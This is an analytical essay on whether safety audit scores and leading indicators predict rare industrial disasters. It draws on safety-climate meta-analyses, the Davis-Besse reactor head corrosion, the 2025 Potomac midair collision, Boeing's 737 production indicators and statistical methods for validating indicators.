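There is little direct evidence on whether audit and survey scores predict serious process accidents. Much of the closest research is on construction and usually measures injuries. In *Predicting Construction Safety Performance*, Alruqi calls the relationships between leading and lagging indicators in construction inconsistent. Limited data is probably part of the reason. *Utilizing construction safety leading and lagging indicators to measure project safety performance* (2019) notes that studies covering many employers are more likely to have enough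 data to show a relationship.

### How strong is the link with injuries?

Meta-analyses reduce the role of chance by combining the results of many studies. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis found that safety climate had an average correlation of −0.33 with injuries after the survey and −0.22 with injuries before it. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues objected that Clarke had mixed individual workers' opinions with the average opinion of a group. When they separated the two, they found that past injuries predicted a group's safety climate better than its safety climate predicted future injuries. Safety climate also became a weaker predictor when injuries were counted over a longer period.

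Most of the evidence compares scores with earlier accidents rather than later ones. According to Bergman and colleagues, Beus's team knew the length of time over which injuries were counted for 25 studies of injuries before the survey and only 11 of injuries after it.

The psychologist Dov Zohar, who published the first article on safety climate in 1980, makes the strongest claim for its predictive value. Zohar (2014) says that safety climate is related to injuries at least as strongly as any other known risk indicator, including unguarded physical hazards. If this is true, the other indicators are quite weak. With a correlation of −0.33, a site in the worse half of the survey scores has roughly a 61% chance of being in the worse half for injuries (assuming that both measures follow a bell curve), compared with 50% by chance.

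These results are also about injuries. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), another meta-analysis that Zohar relies on, used accidents and injuries at work as its outcomes. An auditor can't assume that the relationship holds for explosions, for the same reasons that an injury rate is a poor guide to them.

### Has industry validated its own indicators?

*Growing a Culture of Process Risk Reduction* describes an index that a group of energy and chemical companies developed from millions of records of incidents, audits, observations and other activities. According to the paper, the index combines how readily staff report events, how well they carry out process-safety tasks, whether they complete important corrective actions and how quickly supervisors respond. The paper's full title describes the indicators as "statistically validated".

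According to the published abstract, the index best predicted companies' personal and process safety performance. The abstract omits how accurate the predictions were, how severe the incidents were and whether anyone tested the index on data not used to build it. Such a test is essential because the analysts had searched the records repeatedly for the best mix of measures. Out of 100 useless measures, about five will pass a 5% significance test by chance, and an index made from those five will fit the past data well but fail to predict later accidents. The analysts would need to stop changing the index and then test it on later years or other companies.

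Millions of records do not solve the problem either if there are few serious incidents. A company might have a million inspection records but only three explosions, and those three explosions matter far more for predicting another than the number of records. According to the abstract, the index is also unusually strong at organisations that sustain good safety results, but the good results may have come first and given supervisors more time to respond.

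*Correlating Process Safety Leading Indicators with Performance* (Forest, 2012) proposes a test that a single site could run. Forest, a process-safety manager at the chemical company Celanese, starts from the premise that leading indicators are predictive by definition. A definition can't establish that, but he also wants sites to check it. He compares near misses, automatic shutdowns and openings of pressure-relief devices with incidents that meet the American Petroleum Institute's definitions, using a chi-square test to check whether the two occur together more often than chance would explain. The abstract describes the method but gives no result.

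Most sites would struggle to show that their own near misses predict accidents. An average American refinery has about 2.8 Tier 1 and Tier 2 process safety events a year, so it needs more than three and a half years to collect ten. Suppose the site splits those months equally into those with more near misses and those with fewer. At least nine of the ten events would have to fall in the months with more near misses for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Even if the risk in those months really was twice as high, that would happen only about one time in ten.

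### What did these studies predict?

In *Process Safety Indicators, How Solid Is the Concept?*, Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) reviewed the literature and found little published empirical research and no demonstrated connection between leading and lagging indicators. The two should be connected if accidents develop in stages, because a scenario that gets past the early barriers continues towards harm. The researchers also found no conclusive evidence linking a company's safety culture to how safe it is.

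Their verdict seems slightly too harsh for offshore leaks, since worse survey scores did precede more leaks. It is fair for disasters, because the studies counted much smaller events.

| Study | Measured first | Counted afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne and colleagues, 2010 | Survey answers at 62 chemical sites | Releases, fires and property damage, without the worst cases | Two of twelve statements predicted some minor fires and releases |
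| Bergman and colleagues | Survey scores at 42 chemical sites | Incidents of four grades of severity | Predicted the more severe ones for three months |
| Payne and colleagues, 2023 | Survey scores in 36 departments | Leaks, fires and equipment failures | No significant relationship |
| Kongsvik and colleagues | Survey scores on 28 offshore installations | Hydrocarbon leaks | Worse scores preceded more leaks |
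| Lingard and colleagues | Audits, observations and talks on one project | Injuries | Predicted injuries, and injuries predicted them |

The closest thing to a test of whether surveys predict catastrophes comes from Norway. In *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016) examined earlier surveys from installations involved in three offshore incidents that nearly became major accidents. Only one of the three had scored worse than the industry average a year before its incident. The changes in scores over time were so small that Kvalheim and colleagues doubt managers would have acted on them, and they call the results inconclusive.

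Three incidents would in any case be too few to show whether the survey predicts accidents. About half of all installations score below average at any time, so even a survey with no predictive value would have placed all three below average about one time in eight. A fair test would also need to count the installations that had equally poor scores but no close call, since a manager who acted on every below-average score would be investigating about half of all installations.

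## How can an indicator be validated when the outcome almost never occurs?

The three Norwegian incidents were too few to test a survey, and a standard calculation shows how many would have been enough. Suppose half of all sites score badly on an audit, and their yearly risk of a disaster is 2 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 at the other sites. Two-thirds of disasters should then happen at sites with bad scores, compared with half if the scores were unrelated to risk.

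A researcher has to collect enough disasters to tell two-thirds from a half. By convention, she accepts a 5% chance of finding an effect that does not exist and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of disasters she needs is

n = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

On the bell curve, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. The square roots measure how much the result varies by chance, and the denominator is the difference she wants to detect. If the score is useless, about 34 of the 68 disasters will happen at sites with bad scores, and the chance of more than 42 happening there is about one in fifty. If a bad score doubles the risk, the expected number at those sites is about 45.

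The average site in this example has 1.5 disasters per 1,000 years, so it would take about 45,000 site-years to observe 68 disasters. The 92 American refineries that reported to API in 2025 would take almost 500 years to have that many. A stronger indicator is much easier to test. If sites with bad scores had ten times the risk, 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, nine disasters would be enough, and the same refineries would have nine in about 18 years.

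But even a score that strong would mostly flag sites where nothing happens, because the base rate (how often disasters occur across all sites) is so low. Suppose the score flags 100 sites out of 1,000, and the yearly risk of disaster is 1 in 100 at flagged sites and 1 in 1,000 at the rest. In an average year, one flagged site has a disaster and 99 do not. The other 900 sites have 0.9 disasters, so nearly half of all disasters happen at sites the score did not flag.

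The flags may still be worth acting on. If a disaster costs $1 billion and a flagged site has a 1% chance of one each year, the site loses an average of $10 million a year, and a repair that halves the risk is worth up to $5 million a year. The manager who pays for the repair will probably never find out whether it prevented a disaster.

### Pooling sites and years

The most direct solution is to combine records from many sites over many years. The American mining records contain enough fatal events to reveal quite small effects, but only 21 of those events killed more than one person. If half of the mine-years had a bad score and a bad score doubled the risk of such an event, 21 events would give only about a 25% chance of a statistically significant result.

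Pooling also assumes that the score means the same thing everywhere. The mining records may violate this assumption because they mix coal mines with gravel pits. Pooling records from several decades creates a similar problem, because equipment and rules may have changed.

Thorsen and Njå interviewed seven offshore managers. Several said their company's established indicators worked best as company-wide totals and did not suit their own installation. Some thought there was too little data to identify reliable trends.

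### Testing against a more common event

A researcher can also test the indicator against a more common event that can lead to the disaster. If that event happens once every ten site-years, observing 68 cases takes only 680 site-years, or about seven years at the 92 refineries.

In 2001, American nuclear regulators had a chance to validate an indicator for an accident that had not yet happened. In a pressurised-water reactor, the control rods enter through metal nozzles in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. That spring, inspectors at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, which could have made a nozzle snap off and let the cooling water escape. The industry and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then grouped the country's 69 pressurised-water reactors by whether they already had cracks and by how closely their operating time and temperature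 resembled Oconee's. Because no nozzle had broken off, they could test this ranking only against cracks.

Of the twelve reactors ranked most susceptible to nozzle cracking, five were on the list because they already had cracks, according to the US General Accounting Office's 2004 report *Nuclear Regulation*, so the ranking could only forecast the other seven. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, writes that eight of the twelve turned out to have leaking nozzles and that a ninth had cracks that had not yet gone all the way through. At least four of the seven therefore had cracks, which is a little less impressive than the 20/20 vision Lochbaum credits NRC with.

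That is still a good result, but a full test would also have to count how many of the 57 lower-ranked reactors had cracks. NRC let the owners of those reactors inspect later. If inspectors look first and hardest at the reactors they suspect, they will tend to confirm the ranking whether or not it is right.

The method also assumes that an indicator that predicts the intermediate event predicts the disaster too. One of the highly ranked reactors was Davis-Besse, in Ohio. Inspectors eventually found the cracks that NRC's staff had expected there, but they also found unexpected damage next to one of them.

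### Calculating the steps that did not happen

NRC had asked for an inspection of the nozzles by the end of 2001, but allowed Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, to keep running the reactor until 16 February 2002. In March a nozzle tipped over after workers machined it for repair. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a crack and corroded the head beside the nozzle. NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes a cavity through more than six inches of carbon steel, down to a thin stainless-steel liner. The liner was holding back the full pressure of the reactor, which it was not designed to do.

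A count of accidents would not include this event, since the liner held. The NRC runs a programme to measure how close such events came to disaster. Analysts take the faults that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. If a disruption occurred, such as a loss of outside power, they calculate the probability of core damage given that disruption. If equipment was faulty but had not yet been needed, they calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. An increase of 1 in a million or more makes the fault a precursor, and an increase of 1 in 1,000 or more makes it a "significant" one.

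The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) covers the year before the discovery and includes two other faults that FirstEnergy found later in 2002. If a reactor loses its cooling water through a break, pumps first inject fresh water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate the spilled water from a sump in the floor. At Davis-Besse, loose debris and unsuitable paint could have clogged the sump, and any fibres in the water would have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

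The table gives the main figures that analysts used for the head and the sump. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Size of break | Normal chance in a year | Chance with the damaged head | Sump fails | No recovery | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0048 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.0002 |

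These add up to about 5 in 1,000. The full model also includes other sequences, such as a medium break in which the high-pressure pumps fail and the reactor does not cool down in time, which bring the total to 6 in 1,000. NRC (2004) published a preliminary version with the same result and counted 18 significant precursors since 1979, only four of them worse than this one. The worst was the accident at Three Mile Island, in which part of the core melted.

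Inspectors had already rated the three faults separately and given only the damaged head the most serious rating. The best estimate of the added risk from the faulty sump was a few in a million if the head was sound, because the reactor would hardly ever need the sump. But the damaged head made the sump the safeguard on which the core's survival was most likely to depend. An auditor who grades findings one at a time can miss this, so it helps to ask which of a site's open findings would matter in the same accident.

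### How far can the model be trusted?

The figure of 6 in 1,000 is imprecise. The chance of a break came partly from experts' estimates of how quickly the cracks and the cavity had grown. For the probability of sump failure after a large break, the analysts considered values from 0.1 to 0.4 reasonable and used the geometric mean, 0.2. When NRC changed one group of assumptions at a time, the results ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000. Some NRC staff had also judged the sump differently. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says clogging was unlikely to be a significant threat if the head had failed, while the precursor analysis included it in the most likely route to core damage. Even so, the whole range is above the threshold for a significant precursor.

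The lack of disasters makes the risk model hard to test. Leveson says that very little scientific data supports such models, and that when different groups modelled the same system, their results differed widely. One could check the model by adding up the probability it gives each precursor of leading to an accident, then comparing the total with the number of accidents. Suppose the precursors since Three Mile Island add up to 0.1 expected core-damage accidents (an invented figure). American power reactors have had none in that time. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with an expected number as high as 3, so the model could be understating the risk thirtyfold and still pass the check.

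A risk model can also omit the way an accident could happen. NRC acknowledges that the accidents reactors had to be designed for explicitly included a head failing from boric acid corrosion at some plants at most, not at all of them. In the table, the normal risk of a large break is 5 in a million a year, but with the damaged head it was about 6,000 times as high. Analysts could add the corrosion to the model once workers had found it, but nobody could have learned from the model to look for it. NRC had used a risk estimate in 2001 when it decided to let the reactor run into February. It had not analysed the estimate's uncertainty, which consultants for *Nuclear Regulation* thought was probably large enough to make the estimate of questionable value.

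The programme is more useful for comparing events and finding weak safeguards than for proving that a reactor is safe. In 2024, American reactor operators sent the NRC 165 reports of faults and other events. Analysts dismissed 141 of them at the first screening, and the year ended with ten precursors, some provisional. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 precursors over ten years, the lowest total for any decade since the programme began. But two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the combined risk. A few serious events also dominate Norway's weighted index.

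Hunter also finds no significant rise in precursors over the decade and takes this as evidence that safety management at the plants is effective. This evidence is weak because there were so few events. If the rate had been 50% higher in the second half of the decade than in the first, a comparison of the two halves with 74 events would miss the increase about 60% of the time. The group of the most serious precursors contains only two events, so finding no trend in it provides almost no evidence about whether their rate changed.

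### What the official indicators showed at Davis-Besse

The NRC rates reactors by colour, using inspection findings and performance indicators that the owners report. Green means acceptable. Davis-Besse received only green ratings from April 2000, when the NRC introduced the system, until workers found the cavity.

One of the indicators at Davis-Besse was the rate at which cooling water leaked from unidentified sources. Until mid-1998, it was about 0.06 gallons a minute or less. It then rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty relief valve. After the valve was repaired in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, at least two and a half times its old level. According to *Nuclear Regulation*, NRC staff did not pursue the difference aggressively because the rate was so far below the agency's limit of 1 gallon a minute. The rate would have called for an explanation if staff had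 judged it against the reactor's own past rather than the fixed limit.

Even a stricter leak limit might have failed to catch the corrosion, because tests had shown that boric acid could corrode steel by about 4 inches a year at leak rates too small for the plants' detection systems to measure directly. The official indicator measured water loss, which had little to do with how fast the head was corroding.

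There were other signs in the building. Before 1998 the air coolers had seldom needed cleaning, but between late 1998 and May 2001 staff cleaned boric acid off them 28 times, and the job became routine. Rust collected in the filters of the radiation monitors. In 2000 someone photographed rust-coloured deposits on the head itself.

FirstEnergy's own auditors made things worse by praising the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in making sure that the head was thoroughly clean in their report on the 2000 shutdown. Workers had left some of the acid in place, and some managers knew it. The auditors told the NRC that they had relied on a written report and not looked at the head, the cleaning or the videotapes.

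### Would the same signs have appeared elsewhere?

These signs all come from one reactor that we now know had a hole in its vessel head, which makes them look like obvious warnings. To judge the leak rate as an indicator, we would need to know how many of the other 68 pressurised-water reactors had a similar unexplained rise but an undamaged vessel head.

Suppose investigators study ten disasters and find a large maintenance backlog before every one. Their reports alone can't show how well a backlog predicts disaster, because that also depends on how common large backlogs are at sites without a disaster. If 90% of those sites have one, a site with a large backlog is only about 1.1 times as likely as the average site to have a disaster, compared with about ten times as likely if 10% do.

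An indicator of a rare disaster can be tested with a case-control study, which compares sites that had a disaster with similar sites that did not. Suppose a backlog preceded 16 of 20 disasters but was present at only 20 of 80 comparison sites. The odds of a backlog are 16 to 4 at the disaster sites and 20 to 60 at the comparison sites, which gives an odds ratio of 12. Because disasters are rare, this means that a site with a backlog is about 12 times as likely to have one as a site without. The researcher needs data from only 100 sites instead of thousands, but 20 of them must have had a disaster.

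The auditor should decide which signs to look for before opening the records. The people reading the records should see only what existed before the disaster, or before a matching date at the comparison sites, and should not know which sites had a disaster. Otherwise they will search harder where they know something went wrong.

Developers of indicators often skip validation. Thorsen and Njå drew up 16 indicators for offshore installations from accident reports, interviews and earlier research. They chose indicators that users would find relevant and meaningful, and they acknowledge that none fully met their criteria. This is a sensible way to find candidates and prompt discussion, but an indicator can seem relevant to everyone and still fail to predict anything.

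The unexplained leak at Davis-Besse still deserved a closer inspection, given that the shutdown and restart cost FirstEnergy roughly $640 million.

### Extrapolating from near collisions

Road-safety researchers have a milder version of the same problem, because a single junction may have only one or two crashes a year. They can film the traffic and measure how close vehicles come to each other instead of waiting for more crashes. One measure is the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, and is zero in a crash.

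Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Researchers use it to describe how quickly the shortest gaps become rarer as they approach zero, then extend the pattern to zero itself. They start by choosing a threshold and keeping only the gaps below it. The probability that one of these gaps falls below the threshold by more than some amount y is approximately

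P(y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the curve. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose that 20 gaps a week at a junction are shorter than 1.5 seconds, by 0.2 seconds on average. If ξ is zero, σ equals that average. A crash is a gap of zero, which is 1.5 seconds below the threshold, so the probability that a short gap is a crash is e^(−7.5), or about 1 in 1,800. With 1,040 short gaps a year, the researcher can estimate that the junction will have about 0.6 crashes a year without having seen one.

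The forecast depends heavily on ξ, which describes the shape of the curve. With the same average, the forecast rises to 2.4 crashes a year if ξ is 0.1 and falls to one crash in about 90 years if ξ is −0.1. After five weeks of filming, the researcher has 100 short gaps, and the standard error of ξ (its typical error) is still about 0.1. She needs much more film to choose between these forecasts.

In *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tried the method on right-angle collisions at Indiana junctions with traffic lights. They found a promising relationship between their estimates and the crash records. This is better evidence than most indicators have, but showing that more dangerous junctions get higher estimates is easier than showing that the estimates are accurate. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied extreme value theory to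 data from cars and found that the results depended strongly on how they measured closeness to a collision.

The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for drivers who misjudge a gap, since some misjudge it slightly and a few badly. But a driver who falls asleep may crash without having tended to leave short gaps beforehand, and we can't estimate how often this happens from film of alert drivers, however much we have.

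Industrial disasters may also lack a suitable measurement to extrapolate. The thickness of the head at Davis-Besse would have been ideal, but nobody measured it, and the leak rate was a poor substitute. At Texas City, computer records showed that the liquid had repeatedly risen beyond the range of the gauge, but not how close it had come to the top of the tower.

### Changing the indicator on purpose

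A more convincing way to validate an indicator is to change it at some sites and see whether the outcome changes. For example, API's 92 refineries could agree to a trial in which a randomly chosen half tested their alarms twice as often. Random selection matters because the better-run refineries might otherwise volunteer for the extra tests, which would then appear to have caused those refineries' lower accident rate.

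Ordinary refineries average 0.84 Tier 1 events (the most serious releases) a year each, so if the extra tests halved that rate, the trial would record about 58 events a year in total. It would reach the 68 needed for 80% power in about 14 months, or longer in practice because some refineries have far more releases than others. The trial would still be feasible, whereas one that waited for catastrophic explosions would take centuries. But it relies on the assumption that whatever reduces Tier 1 events also reduces explosions.

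Such an assumption can fail badly, as it has in medicine. A surrogate outcome is a measurement that stands in for the outcome doctors care about. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they often prescribed drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. It admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to keep taking a drug or to take a placebo.

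Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate, irregular heartbeats, but more than doubled the death rate. Irregular heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also affected the heart in other ways and could cause fatal heart rhythms.

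The statistician Ross Prentice (1989) had set out what a surrogate must do before it can replace the real outcome in a trial. His conditions are usually stated as four:

- The treatment changes the surrogate.
- The treatment changes the real outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the real outcome.
- Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, those who had the treatment and those who did not have the same risk of the real outcome.

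The last condition means that the treatment's whole effect passes through the surrogate. This condition failed in CAST. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing irregular heartbeats, patients taking them should have been less likely to die.

The same can happen at a refinery where everyone is honest. Suppose managers double the number of alarm tests by moving technicians off relief valve repairs. The alarms improve, and a smaller share fail their tests. If the neglected valves add more risk than the better alarms remove, an explosion becomes more likely. Managers could not have learned this from a correlation between failed alarm tests and explosions at other refineries, however strong it was.

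Prentice's conditions still require data on disasters, because the second, third and fourth involve the real outcome. They also apply to one treatment at a time. A trial might show that better alarm maintenance reduces both alarm failures and serious releases, but a refinery that reduced its alarm failures in some other way could not rely on that result.

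## What happens when people are judged by an indicator, and what can an auditor do about it?

Suppose a refinery pays its managers a bonus for reducing the share of alarms that fail their tests. The managers could earn it by maintaining the alarms better, or by having technicians adjust each alarm just before its test. The second method would reduce the share of failures but leave the alarms as unreliable as before for the rest of the year.

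In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. A year later the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

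Under Goodhart's law, an indicator can fail even when nobody cheats. In the heart drug trial, doctors suppressed irregular heartbeats in good faith, and a regular heartbeat no longer meant a lower risk of death. Under Campbell's law, judging people by an indicator can also harm the work it is meant to measure. Neither law specifies how quickly or how much an indicator will lose reliability, which depends on what people can do to change the indicator.

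### How a measure decays

People can stop reporting bad events. The Safety Mag's *Three key problems with that one safety metric*, an opinion piece, lists ways for a company to lower its injury rate without preventing any injuries. It can reclassify an injury's severity, stretch the rules on modified duties, choose which contractors' hours to include, or leave out borderline cases. Clients often use the rate to choose contractors, so a company that counts strictly may lose work.

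It is less clear how much under-reporting is due to pay. The estimate that companies report only about half of the injuries they should covers every reason for not reporting. To isolate the effect of a bonus, a researcher could compare reported injuries with an independent record, such as medical claims, at sites with and without bonuses. At Texas City, where the bonus depended on the injury rate, the reported rate was a third of the industry average. If the rest of the industry reported half of its injuries and the refinery was no safer, the refinery reported only one in six. That much under-reporting seems unlikely, so some of the difference was probably real.

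People can also do more of the counted activity but do it less well. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins describes a manager whose score depends on how many audit recommendations the site completes. The manager can put more people on the work or accept a weaker fix for each recommendation. If the score depends on how many workers have had safety training, the manager can shorten the course.

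Finally, people can shift their effort to the work that gets counted. A site that tracks its alarm tests but not its emergency drills may let the drills lapse. This is the hardest kind of decay to find by checking the indicator, because every figure the site reports can be true and the alarm tests can be as thorough as before.

Hopkins thinks measures of activity are the most vulnerable because managers can cut quality "in good conscience". A manager who shortens a course may sincerely believe that the shorter version is good enough, whereas someone who understates how often equipment fails has to conceal a failure, which takes some dishonesty. Hopkins therefore urges extreme care in tying bonuses to activity measures, although he supports paying senior managers partly for process safety.

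The Safety Mag, by contrast, recommends measures of activities and management systems over the injury rate, partly because these measures encourage the behaviour that companies want. Activities do supply larger samples, but counting more training courses gives an auditor no better evidence if the courses are held only for show.

But Hopkins's argument does not hold for every count of failures. Injuries are failures too, and the methods on The Safety Mag's list mostly rely on judgement rather than an outright lie. How easily a count can be manipulated seems to depend on how much discretion people have when they count. Hopkins partly recognises this, noting that the panel on BP's refineries needed a detailed definition of a fire, which included a shorted 120-volt switch but not a fire in an office rubbish bin. Without such a definition, a manager could honestly leave out the switch.

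### The collision near Reagan airport

An indicator can also fail because nobody acts on it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on Route 4, a charted path that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would have been about 75 feet below a landing airplane. According to FlightGlobal, the Army helicopter was at 300 feet.

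The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, searched for earlier signs of danger. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes at least nine separate sources of data. These are the most useful ones:

| Record | Who could use it | What it held |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and a national data-sharing programme | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 |
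| Controllers' mandatory reports | The aviation regulator and the same programme | 90 close calls between helicopters and airplanes, March 2013 to March 2024 |
| Automated risk system using radar | The regulator and the same programme | 15,214 encounters within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021 to December 2024 |
| Radar-based flight tracks | The regulator | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 |
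| Army near-miss reports | The Army | None near the airport, October 2019 to February 2025 |

The largest figure, 15,214 encounters, is easy to misread because pilots may fly fairly close to another aircraft if they can see it and agree to keep clear, and the radar counts don't show when they had done so. Only 85 of those encounters were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, notes that the investigators' initial and later estimates conflicted, and that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

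Even the strict count was high enough to justify an investigation. The absence of a collision was no reason for comfort because, by the rule of three, about 350 encounters that all end safely are still compatible with a collision chance as high as 1 in 115 per encounter.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, had access to most of this information. But it had not used the flight tracks to count close encounters or to find helicopters flying too high. After the collision, analysts found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights along that part of Route 4 had exceeded the height limit at least once. The jet's operator, PSA Airlines, could not see the radar data. The Army had not joined the data-sharing programme and did not collect safety data from its helicopters' recorders.

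Between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that runs past the collision, the automated risk system produced 874 reports flagging encounters in the area for review. FAA staff classified none of them as a near midair collision. They reviewed the reports individually and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. One FAA manager told investigators that reviewers could disagree about how likely a collision was. In 2022 the FAA began a process for finding patterns across encounters, but withdrew it for revision after three months.

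Another indicator was reassuring. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. Pilots received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights near Reagan airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system withholds them below 900 feet during a descent, to avoid false alarms, so the rate left out the last part of the approach, where this collision happened. The jet's pilots heard a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before the impact, but no instruction to climb.

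So the FAA had plenty of raw data but hardly an indicator, since nobody had decided which encounters to count or how many would be too many. The data was only part of the problem. A near collision in 2013 had led controllers at the airport to form a working group with helicopter operators. The group proposed moving or removing this section of Route 4, and later proposed marking danger spots on the pilots' chart. The FAA did neither, and rejected the second idea by saying that "hotspots" were for movements on the ground.

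The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter and publish a database of them. That would help people outside the FAA see a problem, but controllers had already found this one. We should allow for hindsight, since investigators chose which data to examine after they knew where the collision had happened, and other airports may have had similar counts. But the 75-foot gap was visible from the design of the route. FAA rules required a yearly review of the chart, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done one.

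### Indicators that control production at Boeing

The FAA used indicators differently at Boeing. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Aviation Week's *Boeing’s New Traveled Work Process Is Key To Its Rate Ramp-Up Plans* explains that factory workers had opened the plug to reach some rivets and never reinstalled its four bolts, because nobody had properly documented the job. Inspectors missed this, and the aircraft made 153 flights before the plug came off.

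The FAA capped production at 38 of these aircraft a month. Runway Girl Network (2025) quotes its promise to approve no increase until "the quality control issues uncovered during this process are resolved". The safety plan that Boeing drew up, described in Boeing's *Strengthening Safety & Quality*, includes six indicators:

- the share of employees who are proficient in core skills
- hours spent correcting faulty work from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
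- shortages of parts
- hours of rework per aircraft in final assembly
- unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory
- defects found per aircraft at final certification

According to AirInsight, Boeing and the FAA monitor these indicators monthly and use them to control increases in production. The results have to stay in a green zone for a required number of months.

The unfinished jobs are the indicator most closely related to the accident. Boeing calls work done out of sequence "traveled work", and the door plug is an example of it going wrong. But the indicator covers only recorded jobs, so it could not have included the undocumented opening of the plug.

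In October 2025, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines, the FAA raised the cap to 42 planes a month. The cap had stood at 38 for about 21 months, but it held Boeing back for only part of that time. Yamat and Funk (2025) report in *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production* that output in 2024 was well below the cap because of investigations and a strike of almost eight weeks. Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025.

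This also makes it hard to tell what the indicators achieved. Boeing says that unfinished jobs on the 737 at rollout have fallen by 50% since March 2024. That is a large improvement in a relevant measure, but the figure is Boeing's own, and a factory that builds fewer aircraft has more time to finish each one. We can't tell from the accident record either, because door plugs come off in flight far too rarely.

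Good results at one production rate also don't guarantee good results at a higher one. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (May 2026), Kelly Ortberg called all the indicators "very positive" after the FAA's final review for 47 aircraft a month, and expected to reach that rate within a couple of months. According to *Boeing Production Recovery and Safety Overhaul Amid Workforce Cuts*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics, Boeing has moved its target for 47 a month from the northern summer of 2026 to early 2027 to keep faster production from compromising quality.

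The arrangement has an advantage over the one at Reagan airport. Boeing could not increase production unless the FAA agreed, so the factory stayed at its old rate when the evidence was unclear or nobody got round to reviewing it. In the same circumstances, helicopters kept flying Route 4 because stopping them required somebody at the FAA to intervene.

The gate also gives Boeing a strong reason to make its indicators look good. Going from 38 to 42 aircraft a month means 48 more a year. Hours of rework fall if workers make fewer mistakes, but also if inspectors find fewer of them. The share of proficient employees rises if Boeing trains people better or lowers the standard. FAA inspectors therefore need to look at the aircraft as well as the indicators.

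An auditor could compare Boeing's inspections with the FAA's, because the two have issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks since 29 September 2025 (FAA, 2025). If the FAA's inspectors regularly found more defects in their weeks than Boeing's found in theirs, Boeing would probably be missing some. The comparison would be fair only if Boeing could not choose which aircraft came up in which week.

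### What an auditor can check

An auditor who suspects that an indicator has become less reliable can start with the raw records behind it. Suppose a site says it has completed 500 safety repairs. She picks 30 at random and inspects the equipment. If 10% of the repairs are inadequate, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If she inspects 60 and finds no inadequate repairs, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are inadequate.

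The auditor can't use this sample to find events that people left out of the count. To find those, she has to start from control-system data, repair invoices or radar tracks and check whether each failure was included in the indicator. She should also ask about records that no longer exist. In 2023 the control tower at Reagan airport stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and airplanes. The NTSB thinks this made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. It also left auditors without a record they could have used to check how often supervisors combined the two jobs, and one controller was doing both on the night of the collision.

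Unannounced tests can show whether staff prepare the equipment for scheduled ones. Suppose 1% of alarms fail their scheduled tests, but 4 out of 40 fail when the auditor picks them on a random morning. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the true failure rate were 1%, she would see four or more failures in fewer than one in a thousand such audits. Some barriers are too dangerous to test without warning on a running plant. For those, she can agree on the procedure with the site in advance and keep only the date and the choice of equipment secret.

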